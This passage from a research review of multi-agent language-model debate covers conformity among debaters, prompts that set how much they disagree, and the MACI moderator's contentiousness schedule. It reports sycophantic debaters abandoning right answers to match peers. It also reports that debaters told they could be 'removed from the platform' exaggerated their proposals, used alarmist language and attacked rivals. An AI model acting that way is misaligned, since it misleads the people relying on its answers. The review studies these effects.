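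Suppose the question alone makes the right reading four times as likely as a wrong one, and each mistaken response from a peer is twice as likely under the wrong reading as under the right one. Three such responses multiply the odds of the wrong reading by eight, making it twice as likely as the right one. After ten, it is 256 times as likely, and the question has little effect on the outcome.

Estornell and Liu derive three results from this. When all the debaters are copies of one model, the probability that another round changes the most likely reading approaches zero as the number of copies grows. As more responses share a reading, that reading alone comes to determine the next answer. Expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as more debaters share a misconception. The first two results imply that a larger team of identical models should run out of disagreements sooner. They don't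 prove that a three-member debate stalls by round 3, because they are limits in the number of debaters or similar responses, not in the number of rounds.

The multiplication depends on treating the responses as separate pieces of evidence. This is reasonable for independent first answers from different models, but much less so in later rounds, when ten similar responses may all derive from one. Unlike a careful reader, the debaters in the theoretical model don't discount these repetitions.

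The two theories predict different responses to peers. If debaters respond to the number of peers holding each answer, each additional peer with the right answer should help about equally. If majorities tend to grow once they form, the help should come mainly when the majority changes. In a relevant experiment, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, showed GPT-4o the answers of four peers and controlled how many were right, with 250 cases in each condition.

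| Right answers among four peers | GPT-4o's accuracy afterwards (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 14.0 |
| 2 | 61.2 |
| 3 | 89.2 |

One right peer against three wrong ones adds 8 points, and a second right peer adds 47. GPT-4o therefore amplified the majority, much as Estornell and Liu's model predicts. The peers' answers were artificial, but the pattern explains why debating before a vote adds so little over voting alone. A vote would already find the right answer if most agents started with it, and the right answer seldom spreads from a minority.

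Debaters that are wrong also often have no peer with the right answer. In Hao and colleagues' ordinary debates, this was true of 49% of the wrong debaters that kept their answer when they reconsidered it alone. Only 11% of these debaters faced a majority that was right.

Debate can still help, despite the theory. Estornell and Liu tested four models on four sets of questions, with six copies of a model debating for ten rounds. Ordinary debate beat a single answer in 15 of the 16 combinations. Most of the gains were below 6 points, though GPT-3.5 went from 53% to 88% on arithmetic. They didn't compare these results with a vote among the independent answers. They also tried a version that removed similar or irrelevant responses between rounds and had a model refute mistakes in the rest. It did better than ordinary debate in most cases, usually in the later rounds, which fits the idea that repetition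 is partly why debates stall.

### Right answers that debaters abandon

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tracked how debaters changed their answers over two exchanges, using groups of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. Across all groups and tasks, debaters abandoned right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. On the MMLU knowledge test, a group of one Llama and two Mistrals scored 40.0% by vote before the debate and 28.0% after. Three copies of Llama dropped from 61.6% to 57.8%, while three copies of GPT-4o-mini rose from 81.4% to 82.2%.

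Debaters were most likely to give up a right answer when no peer agreed with it. They also gave up right answers more readily in the second exchange than in the first, so the corruption rate seems to rise during a debate. That would shrink the yield faster than constant rates do. Telling debaters to maximise a reward for correct answers didn't help, and in many cases they abandoned right answers even more often.

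Counts like these determine whether accuracy rises or falls, but they also depend on how many answers were right to begin with, so they can't establish which rate is higher. Hao and colleagues looked only at questions on which the debaters had disagreed, and found more corrections than corruptions. This may be because only 37% of the initial answers to those questions were right, which left more answers to correct than to corrupt.

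### How much revision needs an argument

A debater that changes its answer after reading its peers' responses might have changed it anyway. To separate the effect of peers from that of revision alone, Hao and colleagues gave 4,900 questions from the MMLU-Pro exam to five copies of GPT-4o. The copies disagreed on 1,048 questions, of which 1,040 had complete data, giving 5,200 debater-question pairs. Each debater then revised the same starting answer under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing only its peers' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

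| Revision | Answers that changed (%) | Individual accuracy on disputed questions (%) | Majority vote on all questions (%) | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.9 | 76.2 | 3,500 |
| Alone | 37.0 | 42.2 | 77.35 | 4,469 |
| With peers' answers | 46.9 | 44.5 | 77.2 | 4,522 |
| With peers' answers and reasoning | 50.6 | 45.9 | 77.35 | 7,019 |

More than a third of the answers changed even without peers. These solitary revisions corrected 727 answers (22% of the wrong ones) and spoiled 452 (24% of the correct ones). Accuracy still rose because most of the answers had initially been wrong.

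In 29% of the 3,277 pairs in which a debater kept its answer when revising alone, it switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers without their reasoning. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity. Of these switches, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. In another 487 pairs, the debater switched only after seeing the reasoning. These switches spoiled slightly more answers (166) than they corrected (146).

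Reading their peers' reasoning made individual debaters 3.7 points more accurate than revising alone did, but it did not make the group's vote more accurate. Compared with solitary revision, full debate changed 107 group answers from wrong to right and another 107 from right to wrong, while using 57% more tokens. If a right answer is worth 300,000 tokens, the gain of about 1.1 points over the initial vote with either method is worth about 3,400 tokens. That is well above the 969 tokens that solitary revision adds, but slightly below the 3,519 that full debate adds.

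This is the best evidence that much of the benefit of the first exchange comes from a second attempt rather than from argument, but it covers only a single exchange between identical copies of one model. How many answers change without debate also depends on the model and the prompt. On the same exam, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when revising alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, a plain instruction to answer again changed 9% of answers, while an explicit instruction to reconsider changed 17%.

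It is also hard to keep the helpful effects of peer influence while removing the harmful ones. Hao and colleagues told the debaters most likely to switch answers, a fifth of the total, to think independently. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. Instructions to oppose or agree may also lower both rates.

A persuasive argument can likewise raise both. In a separate test, Hao and colleagues picked cases where GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and showed it one peer's wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64% of the time when it came alone and 87% when it came with a plausible but false explanation. The same explanations raised adoption from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus.

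### Whether debaters engage with each other's arguments

Debaters may gain little from argument because they hardly engage with each other's arguments. In *Beyond Answer Sharing*, Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate each reply in an ordinary debate from 1 to 10 for how precisely it addressed a specific argument by a peer. Replies averaged 3.2 on AIME competition problems, 3.9 on GPQA-Diamond and 3.8 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

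Their remedy, TrueMAD, adds a step between reading and revising. Each debater writes advice on each peer's solution, and may support it, challenge a step, refine it or ask a question. Each debater then revises using the advice it received and all the answers. A variant, TrueDMAD, also assigns each of the four debaters a different way of reasoning, such as stating the relevant principles before solving the problem. The table gives the average accuracy of individual debaters in percent, on AIME and then on GPQA-Diamond, using the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. A single model scores 23.1% on AIME and 52.8% on GPQA-Diamond.

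| Design | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 27.7 / 53.2 | 29.4 / 53.8 | 30.0 / 54.0 | 29.8 / 54.1 |
| TrueMAD | 30.7 / 55.3 | 34.2 / 56.8 | 35.0 / 57.7 | 35.4 / 58.0 |
| TrueDMAD | 29.0 / 55.0 | 31.5 / 58.5 | 33.5 / 60.1 | 34.6 / 62.3 |

Ordinary debate behaves much like the two-rate model. Starting from the single model's score, successive rounds on AIME change the score by 4.6, 1.7, 0.6 and −0.2 points. Advice raises the scores throughout, but the gains still shrink. TrueDMAD on GPQA-Diamond is the exception, with gains of 3.5, 1.6 and 2.2 points in the last three rounds. Different ways of reasoning may give the debaters more information to exchange, but scores varied by about 2 points between runs, so the late rise could partly be noise.

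Extra computation accounts for some of the improvement. Bao and colleagues ran two controls with as many additional model calls as TrueMAD. In one, the calls produced general notes on the debate; in the other, debaters criticised their own answers. TrueMAD beat these controls by an average of 2.6 and 3.2 points, respectively, over the three benchmarks. The size of the advantage is uncertain, however, because each method started from its own independent answers and AIME supplied only 90 questions.

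The engagement ratings are weaker evidence about the cause, because replies that look more like argument don't necessarily lead to better answers. On TruthfulQA, a stronger prompt that told debaters to evaluate their peers, without any advice step, raised the engagement score from 3.8 to 5.0, but accuracy only rose from 77.9% to 78.0%.

Bao and colleagues also measured the ratio of the correction rate to the corruption rate, which allows a rough test of the two-rate model. In ordinary debate the ratio was 0.85 on AIME, 1.28 on GPQA-Diamond and 4.31 on TruthfulQA. With constant rates, accuracy should settle at 46%, 56% and 81%, but it ended at 30%, 54% and 78%. The model is close on two benchmarks and far off on AIME, where questions differ most. A single pair of rates can't describe both the AIME questions that most debaters initially got right and those that most got wrong. Final accuracy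 was 98.4% where at least three of the four debaters started with the right answer, but only 7.6% where at most one did, which was the case for roughly three quarters of the questions.

Argument can make the most difference when the debaters start evenly split. In those cases, ordinary debate ended with 93% accuracy on AIME, 55% on GPQA-Diamond and 59% on TruthfulQA. The AIME figure may be higher because debaters can recognise a correct derivation, or because two debaters with the same right answer outweigh two with different wrong ones. The second situation is less likely on a multiple-choice test. The published averages imply that even splits made up only about 7%, 13% and 4% of the questions, respectively.

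TrueMAD's gains take a lot of computation. With four debaters, each exchange takes 12 calls for advice and four for revision, compared with four calls in an ordinary debate. In the running example, if each piece of advice is as long as an answer, an exchange uses 37,200 tokens instead of 10,800. The 3.4-point gain on AIME in round 3 would be worth about 10,300 tokens at the value per right answer used above, so that exchange would be worthwhile only if a right answer were worth more than a million tokens.

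## What the level of disagreement does to accuracy

If debaters mostly follow the majority and barely address one another's arguments, telling them to oppose one another more firmly might help. Several research groups have tested this by varying adversarial intensity. Accuracy changes with the intensity, sometimes by several percentage points, but the best level differs between sets of questions and between pairs of models. All but one of the tests below hold the level constant throughout a debate, unlike designs that lower it as the debate goes on.

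### How designers set the level

Researchers usually set the level of disagreement with a stance prompt, which tells a debater how to treat its peers. Liang's instruction that the negative side should disagree is a simple example. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a numerical prompt, "you should agree with the other agents X% of the time", and calls X the agreement intensity.

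A designer can also give the debaters a reason to fight. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, tell each debater that the discussion is a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser "will be removed from the platform". They describe a debater's goal as a weighted sum:

reward = λ₁ × (success at the task) + λ₂ × (success against rivals)

In an ordinary debate λ₂ is zero. Ma and colleagues changed only the prompt and did not train any model on this reward, so the formula is their interpretation of what the prompt does. The prompt still tells debaters that completing the task comes first.

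All of these methods therefore work through wording, and nothing guarantees that two models will respond to the same wording in the same way.

### Opposition helps when the first answer is usually wrong

Liang and colleagues ran the first test of intensity, in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, on 200 Chinese sentences that each contain an ambiguous word. They wrote four levels of the "tit for tat" instruction. At the lowest level, the debaters had to reach full consensus on every point. At the second, they were to disagree on most points, with some consensus on minor ones. At the third, which was the default, they did not need to fully agree, and at the highest they had to disagree on every point. The four levels do not form a clean scale, because the second sounds more combative than the default.

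The debaters needed some opposition to translate well, but they did not translate best at the highest level, where they opposed each other 98.8% of the time. The default setup scored 82.0 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, and GPT-3.5 without debate scored 80.3, so debating added 1.7 points in total. Liang and colleagues suspect that constant disagreement turns a debate into a contest, but they did not test that explanation.

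The translation task favoured opposition. The obvious, literal translation of every sentence is wrong, so a debater that rejects the first answer has a good chance of improving on it. With GPT-3.5 in all three roles, the judge chose the negative side's translation 104 times and the affirmative side's 87 times, with nine ties. With GPT-4 in all three roles, the counts were 124 for the negative side and 67 for the affirmative.

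The same design did badly on ordinary questions. Smit and colleagues, who call it Multi-Persona, tested it with GPT-3.5 on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from the American medical licensing exam. Its best version scored 58%, compared with 60% for a single model and 65% for Medprompt, a method that combines several step-by-step answers without debate. Across all their question sets, Multi-Persona's final answers were less accurate on average than the first debater's opening answers. They blame the second debater, whose prompt makes it contradict the first even when the first is right.

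They then varied the agreement intensity from 0% to 100% on 376 of the medical questions. This improved accuracy by about 15% for Multi-Persona and about 5% for Du's design, and made almost no difference for ChatEval, a third debate design. At about 60% accuracy, the standard error of a score on 376 questions is 2.5 points. Chance could explain much of the 5% gain, which compares the best of several settings with worse ones. It is unlikely to explain the 15% gain.

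Multi-Persona went from the worst method on the full MedQA set to the best, ahead of Medprompt, when its second debater was told to agree 90% of the time. The comparison somewhat favors Multi-Persona because Smit and colleagues chose the 90% setting using questions from the same dataset.

The pattern reversed on Liang's counter-intuitive arithmetic problems, where the tempting answer is wrong. Multi-Persona did better on these when the second debater disagreed strongly, although the set has only 50 questions, so each one accounts for two percentage points of accuracy. A broader comparison by Smit and colleagues is consistent with this. They chose each method's settings using other question sets of the same kind, then compared the methods with a single model. Multi-Persona was the only method that did worse than the single model on medical questions, and the only debate design that did better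 than the single model on the non-medical sets.

The two-rate model from the previous section explains why the best level can flip. Suppose the second debater agrees with a probability of x, regardless of whether the first answer is right, and otherwise proposes a different answer for the judge to consider. The first answer is right with probability p. When the second debater objects, the correction rate is a and the corruption rate is b. The yield of the exchange is

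(1 − x) × (a − (a + b)p)

The agreement level only scales the yield, while p, a and b determine whether opposition helps or hurts. The best x is therefore either 0 or 1.

Suppose the judge picks the right answer 60% of the time when one side has it. On a two-option question, an opponent always has the right answer when the first debater is wrong, so a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. If the first answer is right half the time, constant opposition raises accuracy from 50% to 60%. On a four-option question, the opponent might find the right answer in only 40% of the cases where the first debater is wrong, which lowers a to 0.24. If the first answer is right 60% of the time, constant opposition then lowers accuracy from 60% to about 46%. These figures are invented, but the first case resembles the arithmetic problems, which Smit and colleagues turned into two-option questions, and the second resembles the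 medical exam.

This model cannot explain why the 90% setting succeeded. A second debater that agreed at random could at best leave the first debater's accuracy unchanged, yet the tuned system beat methods that were well ahead of a single model. Most likely, the debater did not agree at random. If it objected only to answers it had good reason to doubt, each objection carried information, unlike an objection it was instructed to make.

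### How much there is to gain from tuning

Even the best level of disagreement may improve accuracy little over leaving the prompt alone. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) report the most systematic search for that level in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*. They wrote eight prompts, ranging from a "troublemaker" that reasons independently and readily disagrees to a "peacemaker" that puts harmony above accuracy. The unmodified prompt made nine, and two debaters followed Du's procedure for five rounds with every possible pair of prompts, which gave 45 pairs for two copies of the same model and 81 for two different models.

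The table shows accuracy in percent on CommonsenseQA. For the last two columns, Yao and colleagues added a judge or a third debater instead of changing the prompts. The third debater was another copy of Qwen in both rows. Qwen3-32B by itself scored 85.5%.

| Debaters | Worst prompts | Unmodified prompts | Best prompts | Judge added | Third debater added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Qwen3-32B | 82.0 | 83.6 | 83.9 | 86.7 | 85.6 |
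| Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B | 79.0 | 81.0 | 82.1 | 86.5 | 85.9 |

The best prompts raised accuracy by 0.3 points for the two Qwens and 1.1 for the mixed pair, while the worst lowered it by 1.6 and 2.1, so a bad choice of level hurt more than a good one helped. Even with the best prompts, both pairs scored below Qwen alone. Adding a judge or a third debater helped much more than any change in tone.

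The largest gap between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 points, for the mixed pair on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. With unmodified prompts, this pair scored 65.8%, slightly below Qwen alone at 66.5%. Even if that was the worst combination, the best would have scored only 71.7%. Adding a judge raised the pair's score to 72.3%, and adding a second Qwen raised it to 73.0%.

Part of the gap is also chance, because the best and worst results among many combinations tend to come from lucky and unlucky runs. Suppose that rerunning the debates with the same prompts would change whether the answer was right on one question in ten. On 1,000 questions, the accuracies of 81 equally good combinations would then typically span about 3.4 points. That is more than half of the gap on MMLU-Pro and about as large as the mixed pair's whole range on CommonsenseQA. Some of the effect must still be real, since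 accuracy generally fell as the debaters became more agreeable.

Yao and colleagues recommend pairing a peacemaker with a troublemaker, so that one debater keeps criticizing while the other can still change its position. Many of their best combinations used this pairing. On CommonsenseQA, however, one pair did best when both debaters were troublemakers. The evidence against using two peacemakers is stronger than the evidence for any particular mixture.

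The judge's personality affected accuracy much less. When Yao and colleagues gave the judge the same range of personalities, accuracy on CommonsenseQA stayed at around 86% to 87%. A more agreeable prompt may have had so little effect because the judge chooses between finished arguments and doesn't have to give up an answer of its own.

A good setting also doesn't necessarily carry over to another model. Smit and colleagues found a setting with GPT-3.5, then tried it on the medical questions with two other models. It worked well with GPT-4 but not with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model. A designer would therefore have to repeat the search for each new model and type of question, using questions with known answers. Any comparison with a majority vote, which has no such setting to tune, should count the tokens used in that search.

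### Whether debaters disagree as much as their prompts ask

The disagreement between debaters can differ considerably from the level they were prompted to show. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, measured this difference on 50 political and social survey questions with no right answers. The debaters were three versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna, Terra and Sol) and two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. In each reply, a debater labelled how much it agreed with the message it was answering and restated its choice among the survey options.

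Qian changed the tone from turn to turn. Friendly turns included an instruction to look for common ground, hostile turns included an instruction to test each position and not to agree without a substantive reason, and neutral turns had no added instruction. The table shows the percentage of replies with each label in debates between two models.

| Debaters | Strong agreement, friendly | Strong agreement, neutral | Strong agreement, hostile | Leaning towards disagreement, hostile |
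|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 92.3 | 87.3 | 16.7 | 12.0 |
| Models from one family | 81.0 | 69.7 | 19.3 | 23.0 |
| Models from different families | 70.7 | 66.7 | 9.7 | 43.7 |

Without any instruction about tone, the debaters already agreed strongly most of the time, so the neutral condition was much closer to the friendly one than to the hostile one. Under the hostile instruction, copies of one model mostly moved to qualified agreement, while models from different families leaned towards disagreement nearly four times as often. Strong disagreement occurred in only nine of 7,797 replies.

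The labels describe the replies fairly well. A separate model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated a sample of the replies without seeing the labels or the tone instructions, and its ratings matched the labels in 82% to 92% of cases.

But when debaters changed what they wrote about each other, they seldom changed their answers. In the two-model debates, they switched to a different survey option in 4% to 5% of turns. Each tone covered about a third of the turns, so even if a single tone had caused every switch, debaters would have switched in only about 16% of the turns with that tone. Over whole debates, including those among three models, debaters ended with their original option in 92% to 97% of cases.

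When a debater gave way, it usually changed its answer too. When a peer leaned towards disagreement and the debater then strongly agreed with that peer, the debater switched options in all 35 or so cases where both were the same model or from the same family, and in 55% of the 20 cases where they were from different families. These cases were rare, and Qian observed the labels without controlling them, so the results do not show what caused the switches.

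This experiment did not measure accuracy, and it may understate how often debaters change their answers to factual questions. A debater can check a peer's derivation against the problem but has little to check when two opinions on a survey question are both defensible. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o changed more than a third of its answers to disputed exam questions even without peers. Qian's result does show that debaters can write many objections without anyone reconsidering an answer, so hostile wording is not evidence of a productive debate.

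Older designs also vary in how closely the debaters follow instructions. Liang's demand for total disagreement produced almost total disagreement. In Smit's tests, changing the percentage stated in the prompt changed how often Multi-Persona's debaters agreed in the first round, which in turn changed the final accuracy, but it had little effect on ChatEval. A designer who wants a certain amount of disagreement therefore has to measure it in the debaters' answers, because neither the number in the prompt nor the tone of the replies is enough to establish it.

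### False agreement and prolonged argument

Too little opposition lowers accuracy because debaters settle on a wrong answer before anyone has properly challenged it, and too much lowers it because they keep arguing after they have run out of useful objections.

A common way of scoring debates combines the two. Yao and colleagues start from the questions on which the debaters disagree and at least one of them is right. Their disagreement collapse rate is the share of those questions that do not end with everyone agreeing on the right answer:

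collapse rate = (disputes ending in a wrong consensus + disputes still unresolved) / (disputes in which someone starts out right)

With two debaters and no judge, this rate was 55% to 63% on MMLU-Pro and 80% to 86% on CommonsenseQA. The rate combines false agreement and deadlock, so 80% could mean 70 false agreements and 10 deadlocks in 100 such disputes, or the reverse. More opposition might help in the first case and would probably make the second worse. Adding a judge roughly halved the rate on CommonsenseQA, but part of that drop is automatic, because a judge always gives a verdict and no dispute can end in deadlock.

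Other results suggest that false agreement is part of the problem. The lowest accuracy in Yao's searches typically came from pairs of highly agreeable debaters, and the collapse rate rose with agreeableness. Yao and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini rate each debater's sycophancy, meaning its tendency to agree without reasons of its own. On CommonsenseQA, debaters with higher ratings gave up right answers more often, with a correlation of 0.90. This is weaker evidence than such a high correlation would normally be, because GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for answers that changed to match a peer's. A debater that gives up a right answer for a peer's wrong one can therefore raise both measures.

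The most extreme test of excessive opposition is the contest run by Ma and colleagues. They put four leading models of mid-2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) into an ordinary debate and into one with the threat of removal. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find even with a search tool, accuracy was 24% in the ordinary debate and 20% with the threat. The share of debates that drifted away from the question as the rounds went on rose from 15% to 30%.

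The damage was greater on persuasive essays, where no single answer is right. Ma and colleagues checked the essays' factual claims against web searches and scored each claim 0, 0.5 or 1. The average score fell from 0.50 to 0.26 under the threat, while the share of debates that drifted rose from 15% to 81%. On a third task, writing research proposals, the factual score fell from 0.28 to 0.10, but the debates drifted less often.

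The debaters' behaviour changed as well. They exaggerated the merits of their own proposals, used alarmist language and attacked their rivals. This text takes up tokens in every later round where the other debaters have to read it. Longer competitive debates also scored worse in Chen and colleagues' tests.

However, removing the hostility does not necessarily restore accuracy. Ma and colleagues added a judge that scored every proposal after each round and gave advice on the task. On BrowseComp-Plus, competitive behaviour fell nearly to its level in the ordinary debate, and none of the debates drifted off topic, but accuracy fell from 20% to 10%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments made the debaters converge and discouraged the speculative answers that a difficult search requires.

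Qian tested forced opposition more directly, by intervening in debates between models from different families. Qian privately instructed one debater to oppose its peer's central conclusion, then compared the peer's next reply with the one it had given in the original debate. The share of peers whose replies leaned toward disagreement rose from 26% to 76%, but the share that changed their answer rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%, or about four more cases in 300. On these questions, the extra disagreement would have prolonged a debate without making a change of answer much more likely.

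A deadlock can also use more tokens than a false agreement when a system stops as soon as the debaters agree. In the running example of three debaters that read only the last round, a debate that reaches false agreement in round 2 uses 8,700 tokens. A deadlock that lasts until round 5 uses 28,500, and the system still needs a vote or a judge to choose an answer. In Du's fixed-round design, both failures use the same number of tokens.

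## Changing the level of disagreement during the debate

Some designs change the level of disagreement as the debate proceeds. In MACI, the most detailed of these, a moderator takes measurements after every round and lowers the debaters' contentiousness level (CL), a number from 0 to 1, when progress stalls. MACI did better than debate with a fixed level of disagreement in its developers' main test. However, the debates they published do not follow MACI's rules, and lowering the CL on a fixed schedule might have worked as well.

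### From SocraSynth to MACI

The idea of a contentiousness setting comes from an earlier system. *SocraSynth* (2024) describes a human moderator and two language models that argue opposite sides of a topic at an adjustable level of contention. According to *Unlocking the Wisdom of Large Language Models* (2024), the moderator first chooses the topic and the level, the models build their cases, and the arguments are then evaluated. At the end, the moderator switches the models from confrontation to collaboration and collects conciliatory remarks to help a person decide.

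In SocraSynth, a person lowers the contention after the argument is over. Chang and Chang replaced that person with a program that can lower it after any round. They also added a control that sets how good evidence must be before the debaters may use it.

### What the moderator measures

In each round of MACI, two debaters each assign probabilities to the possible answers and cite passages of evidence. A moderator then computes four signals.

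The first is disagreement, D, which Chang and Chang define as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities. If A and B are the debaters' probabilities and M is the average of the two, then, summing over all possible answers y,

D = ½ × Σ A(y) × log₂(A(y)/M(y)) + ½ × Σ B(y) × log₂(B(y)/M(y))

D is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the debaters have no answer in common.

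Evidence overlap, O, compares the passages they cite:

O = passages cited by both debaters / passages cited by at least one

If one debater cites a rash, a fever and eye pain, and the other cites the fever and joint pain, their overlap O is 1/4. Chang and Chang use overlap to distinguish real agreement from forced agreement, in which debaters give the same answer without relying on the same evidence.

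An encoder turns each cited passage into a vector, and the moderator scales these vectors to the same length and averages them. Evidence quality, Q, is the cosine similarity between this average and a "target prototype", a vector that represents evidence relevant to the task. A high Q means that the passages resemble relevant evidence, but they may still support the wrong answer.

The last signal, CRIT, measures argument quality. Judges (three by default) from a different model family than the debaters score each argument from 0 to 1 for evidence, logic and relevance, without knowing which debater wrote it. The argument's score is the average. In one example, the claim that joint pain in both hands favours chikungunya over dengue scored 0.90, 0.85 and 1.00, which averages 0.92.

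CRIT scores also determine how much each debater counts in the group's combined probabilities. Each debater has a reliability score that starts at 0.5, and after each round the new score is 0.8 times the old one plus 0.2 times the latest CRIT average. A debater's weight is its share of the total reliability score. The weights change slowly. If one debater scores 0.9 and the other 0.5 for three rounds, the weights are still only 58% and 42%.

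### How the measurements control the debate

To judge progress, the moderator needs to know how uncertain the group is. It calculates the entropy of the combined probabilities p, which is H = −Σ p(y) × log p(y), and from that the information gain of the round:

information gain = (H before the round − H after it) / log(number of possible answers)

A negative gain counts as zero. The moderator then compares recent progress with what was left to achieve, using averages over the last three rounds:

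- information ratio = average information gain / average uncertainty before the round
- disagreement ratio = average fall in D / average D before the round

The uncertainty in the first ratio is H, measured on the same scale as the gain. A round has a ratio of 0.25 whether disagreement falls from 0.40 to 0.30 or from 0.04 to 0.03.

When a ratio drops below its threshold, the moderator raises a flag. Let F₁ be 1 when information gain is flat and F₂ be 1 when disagreement is flat, and let each be 0 otherwise. With the default steps,

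next CL = CL − 0.2 × F₁ − 0.2 × F₂

and CL never goes below zero. At 0.9, the instruction is to "challenge aggressively", and at 0.5 it is to "build on agreements".

The second control works in the opposite direction. The moderator admits an argument to the shared record only if its evidence quality and its CRIT score both reach a minimum, called a gate. The gates start at 0.50 for evidence quality and 0.30 for the CRIT score. Whenever information gain is flat, each gate rises by a fixed step, up to a maximum.

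The starting level depends on the evidence and the models' predictions before the debate. CL starts at 0.7 if Q is at least 0.7 and disagreement is at most 0.3. It starts at 0.9 if Q is at most 0.5 and disagreement is at least 0.5, and at 0.8 in all other cases.

The debate stops when both flags have been up for two rounds in a row, Q meets its current gate, and O is at least 0.30. The moderator also stops the debate if the token budget runs out or CRIT stays low for a long time. In a condition added in an appendix, the debate also ends once the judges' average score and the spread between judges have been stable for two rounds.

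Chang and Chang state some of these rules in more than one way. In the equation above, one flat round is enough to lower CL, but an appendix requires two. In the appendix, they also measure changes in disagreement directly instead of as a ratio. The default thresholds there are 0.02 for information and 0.05 for disagreement.

In every version, CL never rises, and it falls only when progress stalls. A debate that keeps making progress should therefore stay at its starting level until it ends. The familiar description of MACI, in which CL drops from 0.9 for exploration to 0.5 for consolidation, fits only a debate that stalls repeatedly without meeting the stopping condition.

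MACI also responds to every stall by lowering CL, which makes sense in a deadlock. But if the debaters have agreed on a wrong answer, both flags are set because there is no disagreement left to reduce, and the moderator asks for still more cooperation. Q and O will not prevent the debate from ending on that answer as long as both debaters cite the same relevant symptoms. MACI's only protection against false agreement is the debate's initial contention.

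### Results on medical diagnosis

Chang and Chang tested MACI on 1,500 cases covering 30 diseases. The models received only a list of symptoms and wrote diagnoses in their own words, choosing from more than 100 possibilities. The table compares MACI with the best single model, two kinds of vote, and Liang's debate design, which serves as the fixed-contentiousness comparison. Calibration error is the average gap between a method's stated confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better.

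| Method | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Tokens per case | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 72.1 | 0.126 | 6,800 | 1.0 |
| Majority vote among 20 answers | 73.9 | 0.139 | 92,300 | 1.0 |
| Self-consistency (vote among 20 reasoning chains) | 74.7 | 0.147 | 128,600 | 1.0 |
| Fixed contentiousness | 74.1 | 0.103 | 22,600 | 3.3 |
| MACI | 77.8 | 0.081 | 18,400 | 2.7 |

MACI scored 3.7 points higher than fixed contentiousness, a difference of about 55 cases that is unlikely to be due to chance. It also used 19% fewer tokens, entirely because it ran fewer rounds. Both methods used about 6,800 tokens per round.

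Liang's original design has a limit of three rounds, but it averaged 3.3 in this comparison, so Chang and Chang must have let some debates run longer. With the limit in place, Liang's design would have used at most about 20,500 tokens, and MACI would have saved no more than 10%.

The token counts are also hard to interpret. A round with two debaters uses as many tokens as one answer from a single model, although one would expect about twice as many, plus whatever the judges write. Chang and Chang count generated tokens but don't say whether these include the judges' tokens.

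The choice of models matters as much as the method. With MACI, GPT-4o paired with Claude 3 Opus reached 78.6%, GPT-4o with Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 75.1%, and Claude with Gemini reached 74.5%. The 4.1-point gap between the best and worst pairs is larger than MACI's lead over fixed contentiousness. Chang and Chang do not say which pair produced MACI's 77.8% in the main comparison. GPT-4o alone scored 73.4% in the test of pairs, compared with 72.1% in the main comparison. Using the higher score reduces MACI's lead over a single model from 5.7 points to 4.4.

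Much of the difficulty comes from requiring free-text answers. When the models could choose from the 30 diseases in the collection, accuracy rose to between 95% and 97%. The symptoms were evidently enough to pick out the disease from a list, although Chang and Chang attribute the lower free-text scores to cases with too little information. MACI's improvement may therefore be partly in the wording of the answer, since a model that writes "viral infection" for a dengue patient gets no credit. A complete list of candidates would help far more than the debate, though a hospital can't always supply one.

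### What happens without the schedule

Chang and Chang also removed parts of MACI one at a time. Accuracy fell by 3.9 points, from 77.8% to 73.9%, when CL was held high throughout, and by 6.0 points when it was held low. It fell by 5.2 points without the gate on evidence quality, and by 3.0 points (2.0 according to an appendix) when both debaters had equal weight.

The comparison with CL held high is cleaner than the one with Liang's design because everything else in MACI stays the same. It supports changing the level over keeping it at either extreme, but it doesn't show that the level has to change, because Chang and Chang did not test a constant level in the middle.

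The authors checked the CL instruction by running debates at five constant levels, with five topics and five repetitions of each. The largest information gain in any of the first three rounds averaged 0.18 at a CL of 0.9, 0.23 at 0.5 and 0.12 at 0.1. The difference between 0.9 and 0.5 is within the margin of error, but 0.5 looks at least as good as 0.9, which is a reason to try a constant middle level.

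The ablations also don't include a preset schedule that lowers CL by 0.2 after every round regardless of the signals, so we can't tell how much the measurements contribute. Chang and Chang don't report tokens or rounds for the reduced versions either, so we can't tell from the diagnosis test whether the schedule or the stopping rule shortened the debates.

The losses from removing the schedule at high CL, the evidence gate and the weights add up to 12.1 points, about twice MACI's lead over the best single model. The parts depend on one another, so these losses don't measure what each part would add to an ordinary debate.

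### A test that rewards neutral answers

The second test used 619 news articles about political scandals. Democratic and Republican readers had rated each article's slant from −2 to +2. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus began with opposite partisan framings and debated the rating, using the same settings as in the diagnosis test.

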